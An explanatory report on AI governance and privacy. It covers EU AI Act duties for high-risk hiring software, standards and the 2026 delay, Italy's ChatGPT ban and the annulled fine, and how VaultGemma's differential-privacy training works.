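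The provider then carries out the conformity assessment, the formal check that the program meets the requirements. It checks its quality management system against Article 17, examines its own technical documentation, and confirms that it developed the program as the documentation describes. If it is satisfied, it signs a declaration of conformity, attaches the CE mark and enters the program in an EU database, most of which is open to the public. Authorities and the public can use the database to find out that the program exists, but nobody has to approve the entry before sales begin.

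Article 26 applies to the supermarket chain once it starts using the program. The chain must follow the instructions, assign oversight to people with the necessary training and authority, and monitor how the program works. If the chain controls the input data, it must ensure that the data are relevant and sufficiently representative for the program's purpose. It must also tell applicants that it is using a high-risk AI system to make or help make decisions about them.

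Article 27 requires some deployers to assess a high-risk system's effect on fundamental rights before they first use it. They must describe who could be affected, what harm could follow, how people will oversee the system and what will happen if something goes wrong, then send the results to the market surveillance authority. The duty covers public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and companies that use AI for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance. A public hospital that used the program to recruit nurses would have to do the assessment, but the supermarket chain would not. Applicants to the supermarket therefore get less protection, although a wrongful rejection may deprive either applicant of a job.

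Suppose an update to the program pushes women's scores down in a way that breaks equality law. Under the Act this is a "serious incident", a term that covers breaches of fundamental rights law as well as deaths and injuries. If the chain discovers the incident, it must immediately inform the provider and then the authorities. Under Article 73, the provider must report the incident once it establishes a link to its program, or a reasonable likelihood of one, and no later than 15 days after learning of the incident. The provider must then investigate and correct the fault.

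This duty may work less well for discrimination than for accidents. People usually notice when a machine injures a worker, but a rejected applicant sees only their own rejection. A pattern of discrimination becomes visible when somebody compares the scores of hundreds of men and women, and the two companies best placed to do that would have to report the result.

### Who checks before the product is sold

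The applicant-ranking program, like almost every system on the Annex III list, goes on sale without being examined by an outsider. According to Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, only biometric systems on the list, such as facial recognition, currently involve outside assessors, called notified bodies. These are usually private testing organisations that a national authority has approved. A biometric provider can assess itself instead only if it has applied the relevant European standards in full, and most of these do not exist yet.

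Outside checks are more common for AI in regulated products because the Act uses the assessment procedure that already applies to the product. A notified body would examine the software in a surgical robot as part of its assessment of the robot. Where product law lets manufacturers assess their own products by following standards, they can still do so when the product contains AI, but the standards they apply must also cover the AI requirements.

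After a sale, authorities have much stronger powers. A market surveillance authority can demand the ranking program's documentation and the data used to develop it. If those and its own tests are not enough, it can ask for the source code. Anyone can complain to the authority. A national equality body can also obtain the documents, but since the 2026 amendment it has had to request them through the market surveillance authority. An authority will use these powers only if it has the staff and a reason to examine this program among thousands of others.

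The main argument for self-assessment is that software companies update their products constantly, and an outside body that had to approve each version could delay fixes as well as faulty updates. Notified bodies also earn fees from the companies they assess, so they aren't perfectly independent. But self-assessment works only if the requirements are precise enough for an authority to show later that a provider failed to meet them, and "sufficiently representative" is not that precise. The Act's drafters expected standards to supply the missing detail.

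### Harmonised standards

A harmonised standard is a technical document that a recognised European standards body writes at the Commission's request. If the Commission accepts the standard, it publishes a reference to it in the EU's *Official Journal*. This publication creates a presumption of conformity, so authorities must assume that a company following the standard meets the matching legal requirement unless they can show otherwise. ISO 42001, the international standard that Microsoft uses, does not create this presumption.

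In May 2023 the Commission asked two bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to write the standards for high-risk AI by April 2025. They missed that deadline and a second one in August 2025, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline its research service updated in October 2026.

The first standard under the Act was EN 18286, which covers quality management. CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026) describes it as turning legal requirements into verifiable processes. CEN and CENELEC had published it by the end of July 2026, according to their *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026). It gained legal effect on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*, after the Commission cited it in the *Official Journal*. The other standards were still in development that month.

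EN 18286 helps the provider of the ranking program with Article 17, but the provider also needs to know how to test the data and what results are good enough. Those questions are harder to settle, and people disagree about who should settle them.

### Can a technical committee decide what is fair?

Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for jobs, and careful interviews would find 50 of the men and 30 of the women suitable. A program that shortlists 80% of the suitable people in each group, and nobody else, picks 40 men and 24 women. This is fair by one measure, because a suitable woman has the same chance as a suitable man, but unfair by another, because 40% of the men get through and only 24% of the women. To satisfy both measures, the program would have to shortlist another 16 women whom the interviewers would reject. The interviewers' judgement that only 30 women are suitable may be biased.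 Neither more data nor better engineering can determine which measure an employer should use.

If a standard specifies one of them, the committee that wrote it has made a political choice for much of Europe. Critics object that these committees belong to private organisations and that companies dominate them. Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, examined the joint CEN and CENELEC committee on AI. *Big Tech's influence on EU AI standards raises concerns* reports that 55% of the committee's 143 members represented companies or consultancies, 16% came from universities, and 9% (13 people) represented civil society. Taking part requires time and money, which a large technology company can spare more easily than a charity.

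The group also complained to the European Ombudsman. The Ombudsman's opening letter, *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, asked the Commission how it made sure that the process was open to all sides. On 25 November 2026 the Ombudsman found no maladministration by the Commission, which had taken concrete steps to oversee the standards bodies. But in *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026), published two days later, the Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission to improve transparency.

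Defenders of the system reply that the standards bodies' decisions aren't final. The Commission reviews each standard before citing it, and Article 41 lets it write its own specifications if the standards are late or don't adequately address fundamental rights. Companies can also show that they comply without following a standard. Civil society has had some influence too. CEN-CENELEC credits ANEC, which represents consumers in European standardisation, with contributing to EN 18286 from the beginning and pressing for stronger consumer protection.

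The Commission's power of review is the best part of this reply, provided its officials are willing to reject a standard on ethical grounds when the whole industry is waiting for it. The freedom to ignore standards is worth less, because a company that departs from one loses the presumption of conformity and takes on extra legal risk. Most companies will therefore probably follow whatever the committee writes. A vaguer standard wouldn't solve the problem either, because the choice of measure, which the Act's legislators left to others, would then return to each provider.

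### The 2026 delay

The high-risk rules were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026, or a year later for AI in regulated products. On 19 November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them, in a package called the Digital Omnibus. Parliament and the Council, which represents member states' governments, failed to agree in April 2026 but reached a deal in May, as SCL's *European Parliament and Council of the EU agree Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reported. The resulting Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 is dated 8 July 2026 and entered into force on 27 July, six days before the first of the old deadlines.

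| Date | Rules that start to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The first eight bans |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for general-purpose models; most rules on penalties |
| 2 August 2026 | Most other rules, including transparency for chatbots |
| 2 December 2026 | The ban on sexualised images and child sexual abuse material; marking of AI-generated content by generators already on sale before August 2026 |
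| 2 December 2027 | High-risk rules for the uses listed in Annex III, including hiring |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk rules for AI in regulated products |
| 2 August 2030 | Final deadline for older high-risk systems intended for public authorities |

The argument for the delay is that companies would have had to comply before they had guidance on how to do so. According to the 2026 regulation, the standards were late and national authorities were slow to be appointed, so starting on time would have raised costs without good reason. *EU AI Act High-Risk Deadline Extended to 2027* (Mills, 2026) reports that the Commission estimates the extra cost of compliance at between €23,850 and €40,400 for certain high-risk systems. A company that paid this in early 2026 might have had to pay some of it again once the standards appeared. *EU banks welcome high-risk systems breather from delay in AI act*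 (Clancy, 2026) reports that banks, whose credit-scoring systems are on the high-risk list, welcomed the postponement.

The legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo thinks the legislators wasted the opportunity. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026), she argues that the Act overregulates and demands too much of high-risk systems, and that the changes are "more cosmetic than real". On this view, the EU has only bought itself time. For the ranking program, the amendment largely supports her. It simplifies paperwork for smaller companies and rearranges the rules on sensitive data, but the provider still has to complete every step described above. "Cosmetic" is too harsh for other parts of the amendment, which added a ban, removed machinery from most of the Act's direct requirements and gave the Commission new enforcement powers.

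Leaving the duties intact was a mistake if they were excessive to begin with. People who think the duties were about right object instead to the delay, because job applicants must wait another 16 months for protection that the EU had already promised them.

Some applicants will wait longer than that, because high-risk systems already on the market when the rules begin are exempt until their design changes significantly. The amendment makes clear that one unit on the market by then is enough to exempt the design. If the software company sells its program to a single customer in November 2027, it can go on selling the same design to others for years without meeting the high-risk requirements. Because the EU delayed the starting date by 16 months, products released during those months can also qualify. Frequent updates may shorten the exemption, since retraining a program on new data could well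 count as a significant design change. But the rule gives companies a reason to put off improvements that would end the exemption.

The extra time will help only if the missing guidance arrives. The Commission originally proposed to start the rules once standards and other support were ready, with the 2027 and 2028 dates as the latest possible start. Parliament and the Council fixed those dates, which gives companies certainty, but the rules will now apply even if the standards are late again. The Commission has until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance on monitoring products after sale, only three months before providers of hiring software need it.

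### Fines and enforcement

The Act sets three maximum fines, each a sum of money or a share of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The maximum is €35 million or 7% for a banned practice, €15 million or 3% for breaches of most other duties, including those of providers and deployers of high-risk systems, and €7.5 million or 1% for giving authorities incorrect or misleading information. The €15 million band does not cover the fundamental rights assessment, so the penalty for a public hospital that skips it depends on national law.

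For small and medium-sized companies, the limit is the lower of the two amounts. The 2026 amendment extended this rule to somewhat larger companies, except for fines over banned practices. If the provider of the ranking program has 500 employees and a turnover of €100 million, its maximum fine for ignoring the data requirements has fallen from €15 million to €3 million. A provider with a turnover of €10 billion still faces a fine of up to €300 million.

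National market surveillance authorities enforce most of the rules for AI systems, and financial supervisors generally do so for banks. The Commission's AI Office supervises general-purpose models. The 2026 regulation also gave it sole responsibility for most AI systems built on a general-purpose model from the same company or corporate group, and for AI in the largest online platforms and search engines. For example, the AI Office would supervise an applicant-ranking program that OpenAI sold and had built on its own model, but a national authority would supervise the same program if a small recruitment company built it on OpenAI's model.

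The AI Office can inspect premises, order a company to give access to its systems, and impose daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover until the company cooperates. It can also accept a company's commitments and make them binding. A company that breaks them risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of turnover.

As of December 2026, these powers do not yet apply to the ranking program. Fines for banned practices have been legally possible since August 2025, and the European Parliament says enforcement of the rules already in application began in August 2026. But no authority can fine a company for breaching the high-risk duties until those duties apply in December 2027. Until then, an applicant who suspects that a hiring program discriminated against them has to rely on equality law, which predates the Act, or on the GDPR.

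## ChatGPT in Italy: a privacy ban, a fine and its annulment

The GDPR let regulators act against ChatGPT before the AI Act existed. Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, restricted the chatbot four months after its launch and later fined its American developer, OpenAI, €15 million. In March 2026 the Court of Rome annulled the fine because it concluded that Ireland had jurisdiction over the case. It did not rule on whether OpenAI had used people's data lawfully.

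### The ban and its conditions

On 20 March 2023 a bug in ChatGPT showed some users the titles of other people's conversations. It could also expose paying subscribers' names, email addresses, and the last four digits and expiry dates of their cards. The Garante learned of the bug from the press and opened an investigation. On 30 March its president issued an emergency order temporarily barring OpenAI from using the personal data of people in Italy, and OpenAI blocked access to ChatGPT from the country.

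The order covered much more than the bug. The Garante per la protezione dei dati personali's *Provvedimento del 2 novembre 2024* (2024), which later imposed the fine, traces the whole investigation. The authority suspected that OpenAI had no legal basis for training its models on personal data and had told people too little about it. It was also concerned that ChatGPT produced false information about real people and that children could use it without an age check.

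On 11 April the Garante offered to suspend the ban if OpenAI met nine conditions, seven of them by the end of the month. Outsiders could check compliance with most of the nine by visiting the website. OpenAI had to explain how it used personal data for training, including to people who had never used ChatGPT. It had to provide online tools for objecting to this use and for correcting false personal information, or deleting it if correction was technically impossible. It had to rely on consent or "legitimate interest", rather than its contract with users, as the legal basis for training on their data. It also had to ask users their age, submit a plan for more reliable age checks, and run an information campaign in the Italian media.

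OpenAI reported on 28 April that it had met the first seven conditions, and Italian users regained access. It had published a policy on training and given European users a form for objecting or requesting deletion. New users who entered an age below 13 could not open an account, and those aged 13 to 17 had to confirm that they had a parent's permission. OpenAI only partly met the condition on false information. It said it was still researching the problem, and later told the Garante that it corrected errors about people where it could and otherwise kept the affected person's information out of ChatGPT's answers.

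OpenAI hired a specialist company, Yoti, for stricter age checks in Italy. Users could scan an identity document, authorise a temporary card payment of 30 pence, or take a selfie from which software estimated their age. Yoti told OpenAI only whether the user had passed. According to OpenAI, the selfie estimates had an error of 1.79 years, so the software could easily distinguish an eight-year-old from an adult but would often confuse a 12-year-old with a 13-year-old.

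### The five breaches

The Garante opened formal proceedings on 26 January 2024. In its decision of 2 November it found five breaches, all from before the ban or from OpenAI's response to it. Besides imposing the fine, it ordered OpenAI to run a six-month information campaign on radio and television, in newspapers and online. ChatGPT's false statements about people, one of the original concerns, were not among the five breaches.

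The breach that matters most to other AI companies concerned the legal basis for training. The GDPR lists six grounds for using personal data. Developers can hardly ask everyone mentioned on billions of web pages for consent, so they usually rely on another ground, legitimate interest. A company can use this ground if it needs the data for a lawful interest and the rights and interests of the people concerned do not outweigh that interest. OpenAI told the Garante that more than 99% of the data for the first stage of training came from public sources such as Common Crawl, a huge archive of web pages. It said it could not exclude all personal information because the models needed it to learn how language works.

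The Garante found that OpenAI could not prove it had chosen any legal basis before it started. It did not reject legitimate interest as a basis, and its own conditions had allowed OpenAI to choose it. The earliest document OpenAI produced was a draft risk assessment from 24 February 2023, nearly three months after the launch, and its written analysis of legitimate interest had no date. OpenAI replied that it had released ChatGPT as a free research preview, and that the GDPR had not applied to it until people in the EU began using the service. This is a reasonable defence for the training before the launch, when OpenAI had no office or customers in Europe, but a much weaker one for the following months, when Europeans were using ChatGPT and OpenAI was training on their conversations.

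If the fine had survived, it would have confirmed that a company must choose and record its legal basis in advance, but it would not have settled whether training on web pages is lawful.

The second breach was failing to inform people properly. When the ban began, OpenAI's privacy policy existed only in English, and new users could not read it before entering their details. It mentioned research and improving the service, but did not clearly explain that users' conversations helped to train the model. It gave no information to people who had never used ChatGPT but whose data OpenAI had collected from the web. OpenAI pointed to a pop-up warning that its trainers might review conversations, and to more than 170 posts and papers it had published since 2016. A determined reader could have learned a lot from those publications, but most people had no reason to think the papers concerned them.

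The third violation followed from the bug. A company must report a data breach to the competent authority within 72 hours of learning of it, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk. OpenAI emailed the users the bug might have affected, including 440 in Italy, and notified the Irish authority on 23 March 2023, expecting that authority to inform its counterparts. But OpenAI's Irish subsidiary did not exist until the next day, and the Garante held that a company without a base in the EU had to notify the Italian authority directly.

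The Garante had less specific law to rely on for age checks. OpenAI's terms required users to be at least 13 and to have a parent's permission until they were 18, but the registration process checked neither. Articles 24 and 25 of the GDPR require "appropriate" technical and organisational measures, and OpenAI objected that no law required it to verify ages. The Garante replied that OpenAI should have used some method, even though there was no agreed one. That is a sensible reading of the GDPR, but OpenAI could fairly complain that it learned of this requirement only afterwards.

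The last breach was OpenAI's failure to carry out the information campaign that the Garante had ordered in April 2023. OpenAI had arranged a newspaper interview with its chief technology officer, bought space in two national papers and offered to make a video. The Garante objected that OpenAI had not got its agreement on the content beforehand and that the campaign would reach too few people. This was the easiest breach to prove, because the order had specified the deadline, the types of media and the need for prior agreement.

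The legal scholar Theodore Christakis considered the findings hard to dispute but doubted that the fine was proportionate. In the Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026), he compared it with the €20 million fine on Clearview AI, a company widely criticised for mass biometric surveillance.

### Why the court annulled the fine

OpenAI challenged the decision on ten grounds. In March 2025 the Court of Rome suspended the fine, provided that OpenAI obtained a bank or insurance guarantee for the full amount. On 18 March 2026 the court annulled the whole decision on the first ground, that the Garante lacked the power to make it, and did not examine the other nine.

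That ground concerned the GDPR's one-stop-shop rule. Under this rule, the authority in the country where a company has its main or only EU establishment leads cross-border cases. It investigates and sends a draft decision to the other authorities concerned, which can object. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national authorities, resolves any remaining disputes. The rule spares companies from answering dozens of regulators about the same conduct. A company with no EU establishment has no lead authority, so each country's regulator can act for its own territory.

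OpenAI had no EU establishment when it launched ChatGPT. It set up its Irish subsidiary on 24 March 2023, and the Irish Data Protection Commission formally recognised the subsidiary as its EU establishment on 15 February 2024. The Garante had opened formal proceedings 20 days before that recognition and reached its decision more than eight months after it.

The GDPR doesn't specify what should happen to a case already under way when a company acquires a lead authority. In the judgment of the Tribunale di Roma (2026), Judge Damiana Colla turned to a 2019 opinion by the EDPB. According to the opinion, a company that sets up in the EU during an investigation can benefit from the one-stop-shop rule, and any authority that has not yet reached a final decision must transfer its case to the lead authority. Colla described the opinion as soft law but also as an authoritative guide to interpretation,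 and it helped to overturn the fine.

The Garante argued that the opinion covered only continuing breaches, relying on a passage in which the EDPB wrote that the issue arose "mainly" with such breaches. OpenAI's failure to report the bug, for example, had ended long before February 2024, so the Garante said Italy should keep that case. It had already sent Ireland the part of the file about breaches it regarded as continuing.

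Colla, however, reasoned that "mainly" does not mean "only", and that the EDPB was just observing that a company is more likely to move during a long breach than a short one. She also objected that if the right authority depended on whether a breach had ended, a court would have to examine the breach before deciding which authority could examine it. Several authorities could also handle parts of the same case, as had happened here.

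She accepted that the Garante had been entitled to open the proceedings in January 2024, but found that once Ireland recognised OpenAI's subsidiary, the Garante should have transferred the case, as other authorities investigating OpenAI had done. The GDPR lets a national authority act alone when a case is urgent, when it substantially affects people only in that authority's country, or when the lead authority declines to take it. Colla found that none of these exceptions applied.

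### Whether anyone can still punish the launch

In *Establish, Then Escape?*, Christakis and Monga (2026) argue that the court took the case away from Italy without showing that Ireland could take it over. Ireland's authority to lead the case comes from OpenAI's establishment there, but most of the disputed conduct happened before that establishment existed. If Ireland has no power over that earlier conduct either, nobody can punish it.

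They illustrate the danger with DeepSeek, a Chinese chatbot company that a dozen European authorities are investigating. It has no EU establishment. They argue that if the company opened an EU office and had it recognised a month before the first fine, every pending case would collapse, and the new lead authority might be unable to punish conduct that had already ended in other countries.

The danger is real, but Christakis and Monga may be overstating it. Under the EDPB's opinion, national authorities should transfer their cases to the lead authority, which continues the proceedings together with them, rather than drop the cases. If the opinion justifies taking a case away from Italy, Ireland can argue that it also justifies giving Ireland the case. OpenAI could still use Christakis and Monga's argument to contest an Irish fine, and the two writers suggest that the EU's Court of Justice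 may have to settle the question.

The ruling also gives a company under investigation a reason to open an office in the EU before the authorities decide its case, and to choose a country whose regulator it prefers. There is no evidence that OpenAI set up its Irish subsidiary to escape the Italian fine. It created the subsidiary six days before the ban, and told the Garante that it had been preparing to do so before the bug appeared.

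The Garante said in March 2026 that it would read the court's reasons before deciding whether to appeal. Those reasons became available on 28 May, according to PPC Land's *How Europe's AI privacy rules are being gamed*. As of early December 2026, there is no public record of an appeal, or of an Irish decision on ChatGPT's launch.

### What regulators changed without a fine

European enforcement over ChatGPT's launch has failed if judged by penalties. Authorities in Spain, Poland, France and several German states also opened investigations in 2023, and the EDPB set up a task force to coordinate them. Christakis found that only Italy's investigation ended in a final decision. That decision has since been annulled. The Garante later fined another AI company, the one behind the companion chatbot Replika.

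Christakis also describes changes that regulators secured by other means. Within weeks of the Italian ban, OpenAI changed ChatGPT, which had a vast number of users. Ireland, which critics often accuse of being lenient towards technology companies, secured two further changes as lead authority.

In June 2024 Meta agreed to pause its plan to train AI models on public posts by adults on Facebook and Instagram in Europe. During the pause, which lasted nearly a year, the Irish authority asked the EDPB for an opinion on AI training. The opinion, adopted in December 2024, also addressed when a trained model counts as anonymous. When Meta started training in May 2025, it gave users clearer notices and a better way to object. It also removed identifying details from the data and filtered the model's output.

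In August 2024, the Irish authority asked the Irish High Court for an urgent order to stop X from using Europeans' public posts to train the chatbot Grok. X agreed to stop permanently, and the case ended in September. No lead authority had previously used its power to seek such an order against an AI company.

Christakis goes too far when he claims that none of OpenAI's changes would have happened voluntarily. OpenAI told the Garante that users could opt out of training by contacting support staff from launch and through an online form from February 2023. It had also started work on its Irish subsidiary before the ban. His claim is better supported for the age checks, which OpenAI had not planned before the Garante demanded them, and for the notice to people who had never used ChatGPT.

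Bans and urgent court cases work quickly because they cut a company off from its users or its data. The Garante's emergency order took effect within days of the bug, but the fine came 19 months later and OpenAI never had to pay it. The court's ruling does little to weaken emergency orders, because OpenAI didn't ask the court to annul the 2023 ban, and Article 66 of the GDPR still lets any national authority impose temporary measures for up to three months when people's rights need urgent protection.

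But a negotiated change protects people only from then on, so it does nothing about data that a company has already used. It also leaves other developers unsure what the law requires. A start-up that wants to train on public posts cannot be sure that copying Meta's concessions, which bind only Meta, would be enough. Only a final decision that survived a court challenge could give it that certainty. Regulators have shown that they can change products, but four years after ChatGPT's launch they have not established whether its training was lawful.

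### Proposals to ease the rules on training

The EU may settle part of the question by changing the law. In the Digital Omnibus, the package that also delayed the AI Act's high-risk rules, the Commission proposed a new GDPR article that would let companies rely on legitimate interest to develop and operate AI systems. The law firm Osborne Clarke, in *Digital Regulation*, welcomed the proposal as a source of legal certainty rather than a fundamental change of policy. The EU's data protection bodies saw no need for the article. According to *Unpacking the EU Digital Simplification Omnibus*, they asked in February 2026 for more transparency and a clear right to object if it stayed.

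Agence Europe's *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI* reported in April 2026 that the member states' draft explicitly rejected the new article. The June draft still left it out, according to Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026). But the position member states agreed on 21 October restores the article, now numbered 88bis. It would let companies use personal data to develop and run AI on the basis of legitimate interest, without asking for consent (Cornelißen, *Daten-Omnibus*, 2026). Many developers already do this, but its legality is disputed.

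The privacy campaign group noyb (2026) called the text "digital expropriation", arguing that the article would make almost any use of personal data lawful in the context of AI, including decades-old messages and data about people who had never been an AI company's customers. The Council added references to the right to object and to the duty to take appropriate measures, but noyb points out that both would apply anyway.

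Its central claim may be too strong. The article refers to the GDPR's existing provision on legitimate interest, which requires a company to weigh its interests against people's rights, and a court could decide that this test still applies. But if lawmakers want to keep the test, they could easily write it into the article. Leaving the question to the courts would recreate the uncertainty that the change is supposed to remove.

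None of this is law yet. *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (Rudl, 2026) reports that Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the Council's position, although noyb lists Germany as a supporter. The European Parliament expects to agree its own position in February 2027 and then negotiate with the Council. Its members have tabled more than 1,000 amendments, according to GDPR-OMNIBUS's *Data Privacy Ranking*. In early October, *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co* (Ströbele Romero, 2026) described the Parliament's political camps as still far apart.

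If the article passes, the right to object will become the main protection for people who don't want companies to train on their data. Objecting works best before training begins. Afterwards, the company would need to remove what the model has already learned about the person, and in 2023 OpenAI could promise the Garante only that, in difficult cases, it would keep the information out of ChatGPT's answers.

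## VaultGemma: privacy as a mathematical guarantee

Developers can limit how much a model learns from any one text during training, rather than try to remove personal information from the finished model. Google did this with VaultGemma, a small language model released in September 2025, and published a number, ε (epsilon), that caps how much any one passage of training text can have influenced the model. Few privacy commitments in AI are this precise. But the cap applies to each passage rather than each person, the method made the model less capable, and no law appears to set a maximum for ε.

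### Memorisation and membership tests

A language model learns by predicting the next token, a word or part of a word, in a huge amount of text. Training repeatedly adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to improve these predictions. The parameters mostly capture general patterns such as grammar, but they can also capture particular passages closely enough for the model to reproduce them. If the training data included a forum post with someone's address, a stranger who typed the beginning of the post might get the address back.

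*VaultGemma: A Differentially Private Gemma Model* (Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues, 2025) reports Google's test of VaultGemma for this kind of memorisation. The researchers took about a million samples of training text, gave the model 50 tokens from each and compared its next 50 tokens with the original. A match was exact if all 50 tokens agreed, and approximate if the two versions differed by no more than 10%. Every ordinary model they tested from Google's Gemma family reproduced some of the samples, but they detected no exact or approximate matches from VaultGemma.

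A membership test checks only whether a particular record was in the training data. The tester might guess that a record was included if the model predicts it with unusual confidence, then measure whether such guesses are right more often than chance. Membership alone can be sensitive. If a hospital trained a model only on the records of its HIV patients, confirming that a man's record was among them would reveal his diagnosis.

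When an attack of either kind fails, the model may be safe or the attack may be too weak. *Model Weights, Airlocks and Sandboxes* (Brännvall, Forsgren and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a test that wrongly flags one record in 1,000. Among 1,000 training records, it will raise about one flag by chance, so a few more flags from real leaks would not stand out.

Google's result has a similar limit. VaultGemma's training data contained 13 trillion tokens, or nearly 13 billion sequences of 1,024 tokens. If Google had drawn its million samples at random, finding no match would still be consistent with a true match rate of up to about three in a million, or around 38,000 sequences across the training data. The test also did not cover other kinds of leak, such as a paraphrase that reveals the same fact.

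### The definition of differential privacy

Cynthia Dwork and three colleagues introduced differential privacy in 2006 as a guarantee that holds against any attack. It compares two datasets that are identical except for one record. If a computation is about equally likely to produce any given result from either dataset, the result reveals little about that record. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2023) wrote in a draft guide that, under this guarantee, any harm that follows from the result could have happened even if you had not contributed your data.

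The formal definition is:

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

- M is the computation, here the whole process of training a model. It includes random choices, so the same data can produce different models.
- D and D′ are the two datasets that differ in one record.
- S is any set of possible results, such as all the models that would complete the forum post with the right address.
- Pr is the probability of getting a result in S, given the random choices in M.
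- ε is the privacy parameter, and e is the constant 2.718. Leaving δ aside, e^ε is the largest factor by which one record can change the probability of any result. If ε is 0, the factor is 1 and the record makes no difference.
- δ (delta) is a small allowance for results that break this limit.

The inequality must hold for every such pair of datasets, in both directions, and for every S.

Suppose ε is 2, δ is small enough to ignore, and an attacker thinks there is a 1% chance that a record was in the training data, which is odds of 1 to 99. Examining the model can multiply those odds by at most e², or about 7.4, so the attacker's new estimate is at most 7.4 ÷ (7.4 + 99), or about 7%. The limit is less reassuring if the attacker already had good reason to suspect the record was included.

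| ε | Most the odds can multiply by | Highest estimate, starting from 1% | Highest estimate, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 1.1% | 52% |
| 1 | 2.7 | 2.7% | 73% |
| 2 | 7.4 | 7% | 88% |
| 4 | 55 | 36% | 98% |
| 10 | 22,026 | 99.6% | 99.995% |

These are worst cases, and a real attacker will usually learn much less. *Differentially Private Subspace Fine-Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026) states that no computation on a differentially private result can weaken the guarantee, provided the computation doesn't use the original data again. People can therefore query or compress a private model as much as they like without further reducing the privacy of the original records.

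### Training a model privately

Ordinary training works through the data in batches. For each batch, the software computes a gradient, a list showing how to change every parameter to improve the model's predictions, and then adjusts the parameters slightly. Private training changes this procedure so that no single example has much influence. Google's version had six steps:

1. Sample a batch at random. Each sequence had the same small chance of entering a batch, about 1 in 25,000, and an average batch contained 518,000 sequences. This randomness helps privacy because an outsider doesn't know which steps used a given sequence.
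2. Compute a separate gradient for each sequence. Ordinary training needs only the batch average, so this step adds to the cost.
3. Clip each gradient. If its overall size exceeds a fixed limit, the software scales it down to that limit. A strange passage that would otherwise have changed the model a lot then counts for no more than the limit allows.
4. Add up the clipped gradients and add random noise to every parameter's total. With a clipping limit of 1, the noise in VaultGemma's training had a standard deviation of about 0.61. One sequence can change the total by no more than 1, so the noise partly hides its effect.
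5. Update the model with the noisy average, then repeat from the first step. Google did this 100,000 times, using each sequence about four times on average.
6. Add up the privacy spent. Under the simplest rule, ten analyses with an ε of 0.1 each have a combined ε of at most 1. That rule would give a uselessly high total after 100,000 steps, so Google used a more exact method that takes account of the random sampling.

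The noise doesn't grow with the batch size. If hundreds of thousands of sequences all push a parameter in the same direction, as they might for a common rule of grammar, their total far exceeds the noise and the model learns the rule. In *VaultGemma*, Google's announcement of the model, Sinha and McKenna (2025) therefore advise developers to train a much smaller model with much larger batches than they would otherwise choose.

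### What Google guarantees

VaultGemma has one billion parameters. Google guarantees an ε of at most 2 and a δ of at most 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ for each sequence of 1,024 tokens, or roughly 750 English words.

NIST's draft describes a process that picks one person out of n and publishes their data. This process satisfies the formula if δ is larger than 1/n, so δ should be far smaller than that. VaultGemma's δ is slightly larger than 1/n, which is about 8 × 10⁻¹¹ for its nearly 13 billion sequences. A process that published a whole sequence could therefore satisfy VaultGemma's published ε and δ. VaultGemma's training never completely exposes any one record, because it adds noise at every step, but a reader needs to know the training method as well as ε and δ to be sure of this.

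According to Sinha and McKenna, VaultGemma "essentially does not know" a fact that appears in only one sequence, but can generally supply one that appears in many. This is useful for public facts such as the capital of France, but the formula doesn't distinguish them from private matters that many people have discussed. A rumour about someone's health therefore gets less protection the more widely it has spread.

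### Why protecting a sequence doesn't protect a person

Suppose five training sequences mention a woman's divorce. Removing her from the data means changing all five, and the limit on the odds applies once for each. Ignoring δ, her ε is five times 2, or 10. An attacker who started out 1% confident could in principle become 99.6% confident. Perhaps no attacker could actually do this, but the guarantee no longer rules it out.

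This can happen even if she isn't famous. Google split long documents into several sequences, so one long blog post could fill all five. It also included some documents up to seven times, although it repeated most sources fewer than three times. Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues state that repeated sequences count as separate under the guarantee.

NIST's draft makes the same point with a customer who buys 610 of the 632 pumpkin spice lattes a coffee stand sells in a month. Protecting each purchase would hide whether the customer bought one more or one fewer, but not that they bought hundreds. With taxi data, protecting each trip could still leave a passenger's home address exposed. NIST therefore recommended protecting everything one user contributes as the safest default. A company can do this by capping the number of records it accepts from each user, but it then has to add more noise to reach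 the same ε.

Sinha and McKenna agree that user-level protection would be better where a developer knows which data belong to whom. A phone company may know this about its customers' messages, but Google couldn't easily know it about text from the web. Even user-level protection covers the people who supply the data, who may not be the people the data describe. If five acquaintances each wrote about the divorce, the woman would appear in five users' data.

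### The loss of ability

Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues compared VaultGemma with Gemma 3, an ordinary Google model of the same size, and with the largest version of GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019. The scores are percentages.

| Test | VaultGemma (1 billion parameters) | Gemma 3 (1 billion) | GPT-2 (1.5 billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-E (school science) | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 |
| HellaSwag (how a passage continues) | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 |
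| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 |

Google describes VaultGemma as comparable to non-private models from about five years earlier. That is slightly generous, since GPT-2 was already six years old and did much better on HellaSwag. But privacy may not explain the whole gap with Gemma 3, which also had a newer design and training method.

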